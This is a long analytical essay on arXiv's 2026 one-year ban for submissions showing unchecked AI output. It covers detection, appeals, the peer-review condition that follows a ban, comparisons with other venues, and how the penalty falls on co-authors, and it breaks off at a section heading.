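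Plagiarism seldom meets the threshold. If an LLM reproduces a paragraph from someone else's article, the authors can read it carefully and still not recognise it. Perhaps they should have run a plagiarism check, but the copied paragraph doesn't show that nobody read it, or that an LLM was involved, since people copy too. If the paragraph ends with a chatbot's offer to rephrase it, that offer is evidence whether or not the paragraph was copied.

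Ordinary mistakes are just as ambiguous. If a results section describes an experiment that is missing from the methods section, an LLM may have made the experiment up and nobody noticed, or the authors may have cut it from an earlier draft and forgotten to delete the discussion of it. A moderator can decline the paper either way, but has no proof that AI output went unchecked.

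## How a case is found, decided and appealed

Most papers pass through arXiv without anyone looking for this kind of proof. Authors generally upload a paper's LaTeX source. arXiv's software then regenerates the document and adds a watermark before a panel of moderators sees it, as Dietterich told AIhub (2020). A chatbot's remark in a comment line of the source doesn't appear in the regenerated document, so a moderator would find it only by opening the source file.

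Sigurðsson said in a CERN Courier interview, *At the bend in the curve* (2026), that moderators usually skim only the title and abstract, often recognise the authors, and let the paper through. If an established author has had no trouble with earlier papers, the next one usually passes unless something raises a concern. Moderators examine newcomers' work more carefully.

Hallucinated references are at the end of a paper and meta-comments can be anywhere in it, so a moderator who reads only the title and abstract will miss nearly all of them. This shortcut also favours established authors, so a professor whose student pasted in a chatbot's bibliography is more likely to get past a moderator than a newcomer who did the same. Sigurðsson traced the trust in established authors to arXiv's early users, professional researchers who risked their reputations whenever they posted; someone unknown in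 the field has less reputation to lose.

A smaller share of submissions goes on hold. A held paper may be in the wrong category, outside arXiv's scope, rubbish, or odd in some way that needs checking. arXiv then either announces the paper or declines it. It assigns an identifier only when it announces a paper, according to its help page *Availability of submissions*, so a declined paper has no public arXiv record. The only bad papers outsiders see are therefore the ones that moderators missed.

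Sigurðsson made the same point on social media during the debate over the ban. He wrote that people do not see what arXiv rejects, some of it egregious, and that the extra penalty was largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly. Such an author loses very little when a paper is refused, and every new attempt takes up more of a moderator's time.

### How many papers each moderator faces

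In late 2025, arXiv had about 240 moderators and flagged about a fifth of submissions. By October 2026 it had nearly 300 moderators, an increase of about a quarter in a year. Submissions grew faster, by about 40% a year, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, based on Boboris's figures.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the submission cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 1,360 a day, or four to five per moderator. If arXiv still flagged a fifth of them, about 8,400 papers needed a closer look that month, or 28 per moderator. The share may well have been higher, since CERN Courier reported in July that holds were rising even faster than rejections.

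Moderators reportedly handle about 1,000 papers a day, which is too slow for this volume. Almost 4,000 papers, about three days' worth of submissions, were waiting for announcement in October, 澎湃新闻 reported. Dietterich blamed a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers. In the statement Gault quoted, he said good papers could be delayed by days or weeks as a result.

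Submissions also make work for arXiv's small paid staff. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or roughly one for every four or five papers. Appeals against bans would add more tickets, because arXiv takes appeals through its user support portal.

### What is known about the screening software

arXiv finds cases in two ways: software or a moderator spots the evidence before a paper appears, or a reader complains afterwards. According to CERN Courier, arXiv uses a detection algorithm to identify suspect papers. The same article mentions a quality-assurance tool that flags submissions for a hold, which may be the same program under another name. arXiv has not said what either one measures or how often it is wrong.

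Different kinds of software find different errors. A detector that scores prose style will miss an invented reference in a paper whose authors wrote the prose themselves. A program that looks up cited titles will find that reference but miss a chatbot's leftover offer to shorten a paragraph. Such meta-comments are the easiest errors to find, because a simple search for stock phrases would catch many of them and a moderator could confirm each one in seconds.

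References take much more work to check. If each of October's submissions had 40 references, arXiv would have had to look up about 1.7 million. Zhao and colleagues could not match 1.54% of cited titles even after removing obvious false alarms. At that rate, arXiv would have about 26,000 unmatched references a month, nearly 90 for each moderator, and most of them would probably be real works. The software would have to rank papers by how suspicious they are so that moderators could check only the worst.

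LLMs might help, since they can read a whole paper when a moderator has time only for the abstract. In October 2026, Dietterich said that arXiv was testing some LLM-based moderation techniques but was far from deploying them, according to 澎湃新闻. The first months of the ban therefore depended on other software and on people. Dietterich called the volunteers the heart of arXiv's process for detecting and rejecting low-quality papers.

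In July, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier why progress was slow. He said there was no lack of possible tools, but arXiv had to test each one and build it into a working system, which would soon be out of date as AI tools changed and users reacted to arXiv's measures. This is also a good reason to keep the software's details secret, at least from authors who would use them to clean up their papers. It is a weaker reason to withhold error rates, because publishing them would help honest authors more than careless ones. Boboris described the submission cap as a stopgap that would, among other things, give arXiv time to improve its tools and procedures.

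Natalie Khalil, founder of the AI peer-review platform Reviewer3, wanted preprint servers to invest in checking papers rather than rely on rejecting them. She argued that rejected papers become another platform's problem, and suggested tools that verify references, inspect metadata and test whether a paper's code reproduces its results. She has a stake in such tools, but a reference checker would suit the ban particularly well because a moderator can verify its results by hand.

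### Complaints about papers already online

Readers can file a complaint about a posted paper if they believe it violates arXiv's Code of Conduct. arXiv's contact page directs them to a reporting form.

Readers have some advantages over moderators. There are far more of them, they read past the abstract, and specialists know their own literature well enough to suspect a title they have never seen. Some will find their own names on papers they did not write. But readers can also be wrong. If Roth had complained before he traced the false NeurIPS citation to two databases, he could have accused an author who had only copied a faulty entry. Others may have a motive to complain, such as a rivalry over who had a result first. A moderator should therefore treat a complaint as a lead and check it as carefully as a flag from software.

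arXiv has not said who reads these complaints first, how soon it acts on them or whether the person who complained learns the result. They may well hear nothing. In an earlier dispute over a paper by the cosmologist Phillip Helbig, Sigurðsson wrote that arXiv does not discuss decisions on individual papers with third parties.

### The moderator and the section chair

Dietterich explained the procedure to the news site 404 Media the day after his thread, and Ha (2026) repeated the main points in TechCrunch. A moderator must document the problem, and the section chair must then confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes the penalty. The authors can appeal. Dietterich called the policy a "one-strike" rule, so arXiv does not have to give a warning first.

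The procedure protects authors from a single moderator's mistake or grudge if the chair examines the evidence. To check a meta-comment, the chair only has to read the passage in context. A cited work that the moderator could not find is harder to check. The chair can judge the search only if the record shows which indexes the moderator searched, which spellings they tried, and whether the journal's table of contents was complete. arXiv has not said what the record must contain.

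The chair has a larger role here than in ordinary moderation. According to arXiv's moderation page, section chairs review procedural issues but seldom override a moderator's judgement of a paper's content. A chair who was equally deferential about a ban would add little protection. Chairs may also moderate, as Dietterich has for machine learning, so the chair could be the person who found the evidence. In that case someone else should confirm it, but arXiv has not said who.

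Much of the work could also fall to one volunteer, the chair of the computer science section. Computer science receives about half of all submissions, or some 21,000 in October 2026. If only one in a thousand led to a case, the chair would have about 21 to decide that month. Richardson told Times Higher Education that deciding each case and answering appeals would probably be quite onerous even if arXiv pursued only a small fraction of offenders.

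Dietterich's account doesn't mention any chance for authors to respond before the penalty, and Times Higher Education called the ban immediate. This is reasonable when a chatbot's remark appears in the middle of a paragraph, because it is hard to imagine a reply that would change the outcome. But when a reference can't be found, the authors may be able to produce the missing work or explain the error. Asking them takes one message, and if the paper is on hold, waiting a few days for the answer harms nobody. Staff would have to send the message, since arXiv routes all communication between authors and moderators through its support system.

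### What the appeals rules cover

Abalkina was less worried than some of her colleagues about the harshness of the ban, partly because authors "still have a chance to appeal", she told Times Higher Education. Their chance of winning an appeal depends on rules that arXiv wrote for a different kind of dispute.

The help page *Appealing a moderation decision* allows appeals against the classification of an announced article or the refusal of a submission. It also describes appeals more loosely as a way to have moderation decisions reconsidered, which could include a ban. But an appeal must describe the paper's research and explain how it fits the category the author wants, which is almost irrelevant to whether anyone checked the bibliography. In November 2026, arXiv's moderation page still mentioned only classification and refusal, so the right to appeal against a ban was based on what Dietterich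 had told a reporter.

Only authors can appeal against a refusal. They write through the support portal, give reasons and attach a copy of the paper. Staff acknowledge the appeal and pass it to appellate moderators, who consider it alongside their daily duties and their own professional work. The moderators resolve most appeals within two weeks, and authors who have heard nothing after four weeks may ask for an update. Authors who lose cannot appeal again, and arXiv does not give them detailed feedback.

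Some of these rules would work badly for bans:

| Rule for refusals | Effect if arXiv applied it to a ban |
|---|---|
| Appellate moderators decide, usually within two weeks | Tolerable, though arXiv has not said whether the ban would be on hold in the meantime |
| arXiv gives no detailed feedback | Authors might not learn which reference or passage is at issue, and so could not answer the charge |
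| arXiv may require acceptance by a conventional journal before it considers an appeal | The journal's review could take up most of the year, and acceptance would not show that the authors had checked anything |
| Unusual cases may go to the section chair, who reviews procedural issues | The chair would be reviewing a penalty that he or she had already confirmed |

The lack of feedback is the most serious of these problems. An author whose paper arXiv declines can send it to a journal and get detailed criticism there. arXiv suggests this in its standard rejection letter and apologises that it receives too many submissions to give more detailed comments. But an author facing a ban must answer a factual accusation, and no journal can help with that. The moderator will already have documented the evidence for the chair, so arXiv could send the authors the same document with almost no extra work.

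It is also unclear who could hear an appeal independently. Appellate moderators from another field would have no stake in the original decision, but they might be reluctant to overrule a section chair. The Editorial Advisory Council ranks higher, but the section chairs sit on it, and Dietterich was chairing it by October 2026. He would have to recuse himself from any case he had confirmed.

arXiv's moderation had a reputation for opacity before the ban. In 2022, Scientific American reported that some researchers thought the policies lacked transparency and had led arXiv to reject or misclassify papers unfairly. Helbig's paper is an example of how little an author can do. arXiv's moderators wanted to put it in general physics, and he protested. arXiv went on refusing to accept it in the astrophysics section even after *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a leading astronomy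 journal, had published it. A secretive process is easier to accept when the worst outcome is an unwelcome category than when it is a year's exclusion.

### Older papers, new versions and withdrawal

Dietterich did not say in his thread whether arXiv can ban someone for a paper posted before 14 May 2026. Authors were already responsible for the contents of their papers, and arXiv's officers had probably settled on the ban some time before he announced it, since he wrote that arXiv had clarified its penalties "recently". 澎湃新闻 reported that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references. If so, at least some of their papers may well have been older than the announcement, since only 17 days of the month remained. But the Chinese article paraphrases Nature's report, and Nature may have meant only that arXiv introduced the ban that month.

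Applying the ban to older papers would be hard to justify. Their authors could have known that they had to check their work, but not that they could be banned for failing to do so. Anyone with a grudge could also search a rival's old papers for a bad reference. arXiv could still correct or withdraw those papers without banning anyone.

*Availability of submissions* counts replacement versions among the submissions that arXiv moderates, and Dietterich's criterion applies to any "submission" with the necessary evidence. An author who posts a clean first version but leaves a chatbot's remark in the second therefore appears to risk the one-year ban, though arXiv has not confirmed this.

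An author who finds a hallucinated reference in a posted paper can upload a corrected version, but the old version stays on arXiv with the error in it. If arXiv banned authors over errors they had already corrected, they would do better to leave the errors alone and hope that nobody noticed. Exempting authors who correct a paper before anyone complains would be sensible, but arXiv has announced no such exemption.

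arXiv's officers also have not said what happens to the offending paper. If a moderator finds the evidence before arXiv announces the paper, arXiv will almost certainly decline it. Once the paper is public, arXiv can withdraw it or add a note to its record. Dietterich's argument that nothing in the paper can be trusted supports withdrawal. A note might serve readers better when other researchers have already checked and used the main result. If only one reference is false, a correction may be enough, but punishing the authors for a paper that arXiv continues to distribute would be odd.

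### An invented case

Suppose two computer scientists, Lind and Ruiz, submit a paper on forecasting bus arrivals. Reference 17 is a real 1998 article from a Croatian transport journal. Lind owns a photocopy, but no index lists the article, and the journal's website only goes back to 2005.

| Stage | What happens to Lind and Ruiz | What arXiv has not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software finds no match for reference 17 | Whether its software looks up references at all |
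| Hold | The paper does not appear with the others | How long a hold may last and whether the authors learn the reason |
| Documentation | A moderator searches three indexes and the journal's website, finds nothing and records this | Which searches the moderator has to make |
| Authors' reply | Nobody contacts them | Whether authors may respond before the penalty |
| Confirmation | The section chair reads the record and agrees | Whether the chair has to repeat the searches |
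| Penalty | arXiv declines the paper and bans them | How much of the evidence it shows them |
| Appeal | Lind sends a scan of the article through the support portal | Who decides, how soon, and whether the ban continues meanwhile |
| Outcome | arXiv lifts the ban | Whether it gives reasons and whether it reconsiders the paper |

The moderator and the chair acted in good faith, but they mistook an incomplete archive for a complete one. If the appeal took two weeks, as most appeals against refusals do, Lind and Ruiz would lose those weeks on top of the days on hold, and a competing group might post first. If someone had asked for the article during the hold, Lind could have sent the scan the same afternoon. If the reference had been hallucinated, she would have had nothing to send, and the chair would have had much better evidence for the ban.

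## The one-year ban and the peer-review condition after it

If Lind had been unable to produce the article, arXiv would have refused all submissions from her and Ruiz for a year and then, under the peer-review condition, taken only papers that a reputable venue had accepted. Both restrictions apply even to a first offence.

The one-year ban blocks an author's sound papers as well as careless ones. The peer-review condition that follows allows sound papers onto arXiv, but delays them and shifts the work of vetting them from arXiv's moderators to outside referees.

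### How long the condition lasts

Dietterich's thread gave no end date for the condition, and readers interpreted its duration differently. Ars Technica (2026) called it a "permanent requirement" the next day. The economist Joy Buchanan, on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, described it as essentially a lifetime ban from using arXiv for preprints. She wrote that some researchers who had seemed happy with the one-year ban became nervous when she pointed this out online. 4gravitons interpreted the condition as a kind of "probation" covering an author's next few papers.

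arXiv's leaders may not have settled the details themselves. A comment under the Ars Technica article on 16 May, most likely by its author, John Timmer, said that the head of arXiv had described decision-making on the issue as "in flux". arXiv's leadership later confirmed to the site that the policy was official. The article does not make clear whether that confirmation extended to the word "permanent".

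In July, Sigurðsson gave CERN Courier a fuller account, which differs from the thread in three ways. Authors can request reinstatement after the year, so their access apparently does not return automatically. arXiv then imposes the peer-review condition "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, whereas Dietterich had announced it for everyone. After three submissions that meet the condition, there is typically "no further restraint".

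Sigurðsson's account is more reliable on how long the condition lasts, because it is later and more specific and comes from the officer responsible for the whole repository. It is consistent with the thread, where Dietterich gave no end date but did not rule one out, and it roughly matches what 4gravitons had guessed.

The two men disagree about who faces the condition. Sigurðsson may have been describing all suspensions, including those unrelated to AI. If so, everyone banned for unchecked AI output might still face the condition, and authors would be wise to expect it. They also cannot be sure that arXiv will grant a request for reinstatement, or that an accepted paper counts towards the three if arXiv declines it for some other reason.

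### One author's route back

Suppose arXiv bans Sen, a machine-learning researcher, on 15 June 2026. She finishes one paper in January 2027, a second in May 2027 and a third in January 2028. She can submit each to a conference or a journal.

ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set its 2026 deadline for full papers at 28 January. In this hypothetical example, ICML keeps that date and announces decisions on 1 May, and another conference takes papers until 10 May and decides on 25 September. The journal takes a year, including one round of revisions, and every paper is accepted at the first attempt. arXiv reinstates Sen on the day she asks but imposes the peer-review condition.

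| Step | Conferences | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the ban | 15 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Reinstatement | 15 June 2027 | 15 June 2027 |
| Acceptance of the first paper | 1 May 2027, but Sen cannot post it until 15 June | 28 January 2028 |
| Acceptance of the second paper | 25 September 2027 | 10 May 2028 |
| Acceptance of the third paper, which she posts the same day | 1 May 2028 | 28 January 2029 |
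| Total time under restrictions | 22½ months | 31½ months |

If Sen chooses the journal, she posts nothing new on arXiv for more than 19 months, because she has no accepted paper when the ban ends. A slower journal, which is common in mathematics, would make the wait longer.

Rejections add more time. If the conference turned down Sen's third paper in May 2028 and another accepted it in September, her restrictions would last just over 27 months. At a selective conference that accepts one paper in four, an average author needs 12 submissions, counting resubmissions, to get three acceptances.

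The restrictions can also end much sooner. The announced terms do not prohibit Sen from collecting acceptances during the ban. If she had three by 15 June 2027, the submission cap would let her post two that month and the third on 1 July, and her restrictions would end after twelve and a half months. The head of a large laboratory could manage that easily. A doctoral student who finishes one paper a year, and hears from a conference each May, would be under restrictions until May 2029, nearly three years after the ban began. The penalty therefore lasts much longer for people who publish little, many of whom are early in their careers.

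Sen could post her papers elsewhere in the meantime. The 2026 NeurIPS main-track handbook allows authors to put preprints on other repositories, personal websites or social media. Under the handbook, reviewers treat arXiv papers like any other published papers when judging which work came first. A personal website would give her papers a public date, but far fewer people would read them there than on arXiv.

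### What a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" might be

arXiv has published no list of venues that satisfy the condition. Sigurðsson spoke of a reputable journal or conference, which leaves out blogs and other preprint servers but does not settle the status of workshops. These are small meetings attached to large conferences, and many of them review papers lightly. Nor has arXiv said what it makes of journals that charge authors and accept nearly everything.

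A loose reading of "reputable" would help the worst offenders most. Dietterich told Nature that some of the AI-generated content comes from paper mills, which sell citations and authorship slots on manuscripts that journals have already accepted. A banned author could buy three such slots and meet the condition without writing anything. Abalkina told Times Higher Education that paper mills had also offered for sale many papers that were later submitted to scientific conferences.

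Even a respectable venue may not check references. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a paper published in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in November 2025, in which five of the 17 references do not appear to exist. One of them credited Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, with an article he never wrote. The paper's last author was the journal's editor-in-chief. Acceptance is useful to arXiv because it shows that referees found a paper worth publishing, but it is weak evidence that the author has become more careful with AI output.

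arXiv does have experience with conditions of this kind. It already asks authors of computer science surveys and position papers for proof of acceptance, as Data & Society noted, and banned authors will probably have to supply similar documents.

arXiv's older power to limit some authors to conventionally published work is stricter than the new condition in three respects. It requires publication, which can come months after acceptance. It mentions only journals, while computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. And it is open-ended, whereas the new condition normally stops after three papers. If arXiv in fact imposes the new condition only in some cases, as Sigurðsson said, it is a milder version of a power that arXiv already had.

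### Whether a year is too harsh for one bad reference

Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, quotes Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, who compared citing a hallucinated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit. He thought it deserved a ticket, not "the death penalty". He said that economics papers pass back and forth between several co-authors, which introduces errors, and that for some authors an hour is worth thousands of dollars. He also argued that invented references do little damage because they are so obviously wrong, and that citing a real work for a claim it doesn't contain is much worse.

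Miller is right about miscited works, but his point about cost is weak. Looking up 40 references at one a minute takes 40 minutes. Even at $2,000 an hour, that comes to about $1,300, and an assistant can do it for far less. Invented references are also not always obvious, since some get past referees and into other people's bibliographies.

Luca Ambrogioni, who teaches AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, made a better argument. *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his view that false citations are fairly serious but a leftover prompt is merely sloppy. He said that papers are long and even a good one may contain a copy-and-paste mistake in its supplement. He called a permanent penalty for one such mistake absurd.

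The three-paper limit largely answers his complaint about permanence, but not his complaint about long papers. Suppose a careful researcher has a one in 200 chance of leaving a chatbot's remark in any given paper. Over a career of 100 papers, the probability of doing so at least once is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39.

A one-strike rule therefore puts many careful people who publish a lot at risk, if arXiv finds their mistakes. It treats one lapse in 100 papers the same as a lapse in an author's only paper, although the second author has given arXiv much less reason for trust. Giving a warning for the first isolated lapse would distinguish the two cases, and the Code of Conduct already provides for warnings.

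Dietterich's main defence, that people who miss simple errors have probably missed others, is strongest when the simple errors are numerous and weakest when someone's software added one false entry to an otherwise correct reference list. Abalkina gave Times Higher Education a different defence, that the measure "is aimed mainly at paper mills rather than legitimate authors". She is probably right about the aim, but the announced terms do not distinguish between the two, so a paper mill's customer and a hurried professor get the same one-year ban for the same false reference. The appeal she also mentioned helps authors who can show that the evidence is wrong. arXiv has not said that it will shorten a ban when the evidence is right but the lapse was small.

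Others thought the penalty was mild. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher who looks for fake references in education journals, told Grove that a year should be "an absolute minimum", since citing an invented work means the author never read it. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, would also retract the paper, even in unintentional cases, because readers can no longer trust it. Sholto David, who is known for finding manipulated images in cancer research, thought arXiv's policy seemed reasonable at first glance. But he was wary of harsher sanctions in general because he feared they could catch people unfairly, especially students.

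Grove mentions two attorneys whom a major American appeals court suspended for six months after they repeatedly filed briefs with hallucinated cases. arXiv's ban is twice as long and needs only one offence. But a banned researcher can still work, publish in journals and speak at conferences, while a suspended lawyer cannot appear before that court at all.

A one-year ban is easy to justify for a table of invented results or a bibliography in which a third of the works do not exist, but hard to justify for a single reference that a formatting tool added the night before a deadline. The ban lasts a year in every case. arXiv seems to have left itself room to treat these cases differently in the peer-review condition that follows, because Sigurðsson said that the condition depends on the reason for the suspension.

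The fixed length would at least be fair if arXiv caught well-known and unknown authors equally often. A user on X predicted that arXiv would spare people at prestigious institutions. Dietterich agreed that the detection software and the moderators could both be biased, and invited researchers to study this.

### Sanctions at conferences, journals and other servers

Conferences mostly penalize the paper rather than its authors. The program chairs of ACL (2026), the leading conference on the computer processing of human language, rejected more than 100 papers that they had already accepted, because the final versions cited works that do not exist. Software flagged possible problems, and then senior members of the program committee checked every flagged citation by hand. The chairs acknowledged that some authors may already have booked their travel. After meeting with ACL's executive, they added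 that the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. There is no ban on the authors in the chairs' statement.

ACL's rule is broader than arXiv's in that it covers non-existent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so the chairs did not have to work out where a reference came from. Under arXiv's rule, by contrast, an author might escape the ban by admitting to having made up the reference.

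Which penalty is worse probably depends on the author. An author rejected by ACL loses a publication that may matter for a job or a doctorate, but can submit the corrected paper again within months. A banned arXiv author keeps every publication but loses a year of early circulation for all papers, not just the faulty one. A student with a single paper might well prefer arXiv's ban, while a senior researcher with ten papers in progress would probably prefer ACL's rejection.

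NeurIPS has become firmer since its board responded mildly to the 53 papers from 2025. Reviewers that year already had instructions to flag hallucinations, according to the board's statement, which Jessica quoted. The 2026 handbook says outright that hallucinated citations violate the conference's Code of Conduct and that authors are responsible for all references. It sets no specific penalty, though the organisers might use measures like those NeurIPS may take for breaches of its separate Code of Ethics: revoking a paper's publication, informing the authors' institutions, passing their names to sister conferences or imposing sanctions at future meetings.

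ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* does not mention fake references either, though it forbids fraudulent or knowingly inaccurate statements. For some offences, the conference may reject every submission by the same author. One such offence is prompt injection (hiding text in a paper to manipulate any LLM that reviews it), and the rule applies even if some of the authors did not know about it. ICML also keeps a list of people who have violated its standards and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask. For a researcher who depends on such venues, being on that list could be more damaging than a one-year ban from arXiv.

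Journals usually correct or retract. The British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers from its journals in May 2026, the month of Dietterich's announcement, over suspected AI-generated references. In a statement to Grove, the association said that its publisher's platform automatically screens submissions for referencing errors and alerts the editors, who may then reject the article or ask the author for corrections, depending on the severity and context of the errors. arXiv's ban is not graduated in this way. But editors must spend time on every case under the graduated approach, which is easier for a journal with a few hundred submissions than for a repository with 40,000 a month.

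Other bodies decide whether a retraction can have later consequences for the author. India's main research funder, the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, is about to make grant applicants declare any retractions from the past five years and the reasons for them. Sanders told Grove that retractions exist to correct the literature, not to punish, and that universities should investigate the people involved because they can see documents that journals cannot. arXiv has neither those documents nor an employer's powers, and the sanction it controls directly is restricting access to its own site.

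Nature described arXiv's policy as one of the most far-reaching responses by a preprint server to low-quality AI content. It reported that some servers ban authors who break their guidelines, and others have stopped accepting whole categories of submission. Excluding a category requires no evidence against anyone, but it also shuts out careful authors. arXiv now uses both approaches, banning authors and restricting computer science surveys.

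A ban from arXiv does not apply to other servers, so a banned author can upload the same paper elsewhere. Khalil told Nature that banned researchers would do this. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to host that work, and that platforms would have to work together to weed out faulty references. arXiv has not announced any arrangement for sharing the names of banned authors.

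## How the penalty falls on co-authors

Some banned authors will have had no part in writing the offending passage. Under arXiv's generative-AI policy, authors are "each individually" responsible for the whole paper, so the person who wrote the proof is also responsible for the bibliography.

arXiv has published no rule that every co-author must serve the ban, and Dietterich's thread gives the ban's length but doesn't specify who serves it. The best evidence comes from CERN Courier, which reported in July that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible but would not suspend the entire author list of a team of thousands. Being held responsible doesn't automatically mean being banned, but arXiv would hardly need that exception if it normally banned only the person at fault.

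Treating the co-authors alike has some logic. If any of them had looked up a hallucinated reference after the last edit, they would presumably have removed it, so its presence counts against them all. But perhaps only one of them used an LLM, and the others did not know there was AI output to check. Dietterich's criterion is that "the authors" did not check the AI output, which leaves open whether each of them had to know about it.

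People raised the problem as soon as Dietterich posted the announcement. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich whether arXiv would ban him too if someone put his name on an AI-generated paper without his knowledge. Another mathematician, Pierre Colmez, predicted "a lot of fun" in fields where papers have a huge number of co-authors. Felipe Herrera welcomed the ban but thought arXiv would need to have co-authors confirm their authorship. The announcement doesn't address these points. Sigurðsson gave the clearest answers two months later.

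### A student's references and a supervisor's approval

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student, Weber, asks a chatbot for six more references on the night she finishes a paper and pastes them in without reading them. Her supervisor, Costa, reads the draft for its argument and approves it without opening any of the six works, two of which do not exist.

Both Costa and Weber face the ban. Costa agreed to be an author, and under the policy he can't pass the blame to Weber. The result would be the same if Costa had pasted in the references and Weber, whose doctorate depends on him, had been afraid to question them.

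arXiv has more discretion over what happens after the year. Because the peer-review condition depends on the reason for the suspension, arXiv could perhaps impose it on Weber and spare Costa. But Sigurðsson did not say that arXiv distinguishes between authors of the same paper, and to do so it would have to rely on their own account of who did what.

Costa has a weak case for leniency. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes authorship criteria for medical journals in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. Under these criteria, general supervision of a research group does not by itself make someone an author, and every author must approve the final version. By that standard, Costa either had a duty to read what he approved or should not have been on the paper.

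The political scientist Scott Gehlbach holds himself to a stricter rule. He thinks an author's name on a paper means that the author has verified every claim, number and proof in it, including a student's code, and has read the papers cited in an introduction that someone else wrote. He argues that the ban changes nothing for people who already work this way, and that anyone who finds it unreasonable might ask what their name on earlier papers was worth.

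Costa's ban could also hurt students who had no part in Weber's paper. arXiv has not said whether a ban stops only an author's own uploads or every paper that lists them. The submission cap applies only to the person who uploads, according to telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger who expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns uploading. A ban with the same loophole would be nearly useless, since any colleague could upload for Costa, so arXiv probably means to refuse every paper that lists him.

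In that case, his other students could not post their joint work with him for a year. Leaving his name off to get past the ban would misrepresent who did the work and violate the ICMJE criteria, under which a paper must list everyone who qualifies as an author.

### A specialist who wrote one section

Hale, a statistician, analyses the data for a paper on crop disease that has 11 other authors. One of them has a chatbot draft the historical introduction, which cites an invented article. Hale has never studied the history of crop disease and does not know that anyone used a chatbot.

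Nothing Dietterich or Sigurðsson has said exempts her, so all 12 authors could be banned for a year. It is unclear how large a team must be before arXiv stops banning every author. Sigurðsson spoke of thousands, so 12 is presumably too few, but the members of a team of 60 or 300 can't tell whether they would all be banned.

Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, objected to the ban's effect on large teams in an article that ScienceAlert republished. He thought it reasonable to expect each author to answer for the whole paper when people worked alone or in groups of two or three. But many papers now have four or five authors and some have hundreds, each trusting the others to do their own part properly. If one person among dozens or hundreds lets in a hallucinated reference, he wrote, "banning the lot seems harsh".

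luispedro, who has worked in both computer science and the life sciences, made the same objection from experience. A computer science paper may represent less than a year of one person's work, by two or three authors who all know it intimately. A paper in the life sciences can take more than ten person-years and have 20 or 30 authors, several of whom were never active on it at the same time. Some of them could not judge all of it even in principle, and he regards that as the point of collaborating.

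Wilkins quotes Miller, the economist who compared a false reference to a minor speeding offence, asking what happens when a citation is in a language that one author can't read, or concerns technical material that only another author understands.

The ban requires evidence that a moderator can recognise without refereeing the paper, and a co-author can usually recognise the same evidence. These objections would be very strong if the ban punished bad science, because Hale can't tell whether a plant pathologist has interpreted an infection experiment correctly. But he can notice a chatbot's offer to shorten a paragraph without knowing any botany. Miller's author can find out whether a Japanese article exists without reading Japanese, though he would need to read it to judge whether the article supports the claim. If the article exists but doesn't support the claim, the citation doesn't lead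 to a ban without other evidence.

Most of the faults that Hale could not have seen entered the paper after she read it. For example, a colleague may have run the bibliography through a chatbot an hour before the deadline. Hale can protect herself by asking to see the exact files before anyone uploads them, but she has no protection if a colleague changes them afterwards.

### Authors listed without their consent

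What Kontorovich described already happens at disreputable journals. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert that he was listed as an author of a paper he had not written, on intelligent systems and sustainable development. The subject was close to his own research, but he could see from the text and references that AI had generated the paper.

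Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web domain, which told him the article was gone. But it was still online under someone else's name, and two days later the name changed again. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 retold the story from an investigation by Times Higher Education. Its article *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) reports that a related journal published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell.

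Researchers should not face a ban over a paper that lists them without their consent. CERN Courier reported that joint responsibility applies only when everyone listed has consented. Sigurðsson called adding an author without their knowledge "a major academic misconduct" and said it would generally lead to a referral to the relevant institutions. The uploader would also have broken arXiv's submission terms, which require submitters to affirm that their co-authors agreed.

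arXiv relies on that affirmation and does not have each co-author confirm it. According to its help page *Authority Records*, the person who uploads a paper automatically becomes one of its registered owners. The other authors can register with a password that the submitter receives, or send a request that staff verify. Someone who has registered as an author can hardly claim not to have known about the paper. But failing to register proves nothing, because co-authors don't have to do it.

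The help page also distinguishes between falsified authorship and disputes among authors. Someone listed on a paper they had never heard of can report this to arXiv's user support, and staff may then contact the submitter. arXiv does not adjudicate disputes over authorship or submission, but refers them to the submitting author's institution. If an officer there reports the findings, arXiv considers what to do.

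Some cases fall between the two. A researcher might agree in March to join a paper but never see the version a colleague uploads in June, with a bibliography generated by a chatbot. She agreed to be an author but never approved that submission. arXiv would probably treat this as a dispute, and a university inquiry could take longer than the ban. arXiv has not said whether it would lift the ban during the inquiry, or what it would do if the submitter had no institution.

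The exception also gives guilty co-authors a reason to deny that they consented. Emails would often expose a false denial, since someone who had commented on three drafts could not plausibly claim ignorance. Herrera's confirmation step would settle most cases in advance, but if September's 40,363 submissions averaged five authors each, arXiv would have needed about 200,000 confirmations that month. One author on holiday could also hold up a paper.

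arXiv could more simply notify every author without waiting for replies. ICMJE similarly recommends that journal editors send copies of all correspondence to every listed author. A dishonest submitter could still supply a false address for a famous co-author, so arXiv would need to take addresses from its own accounts where possible.

### A collaboration of thousands

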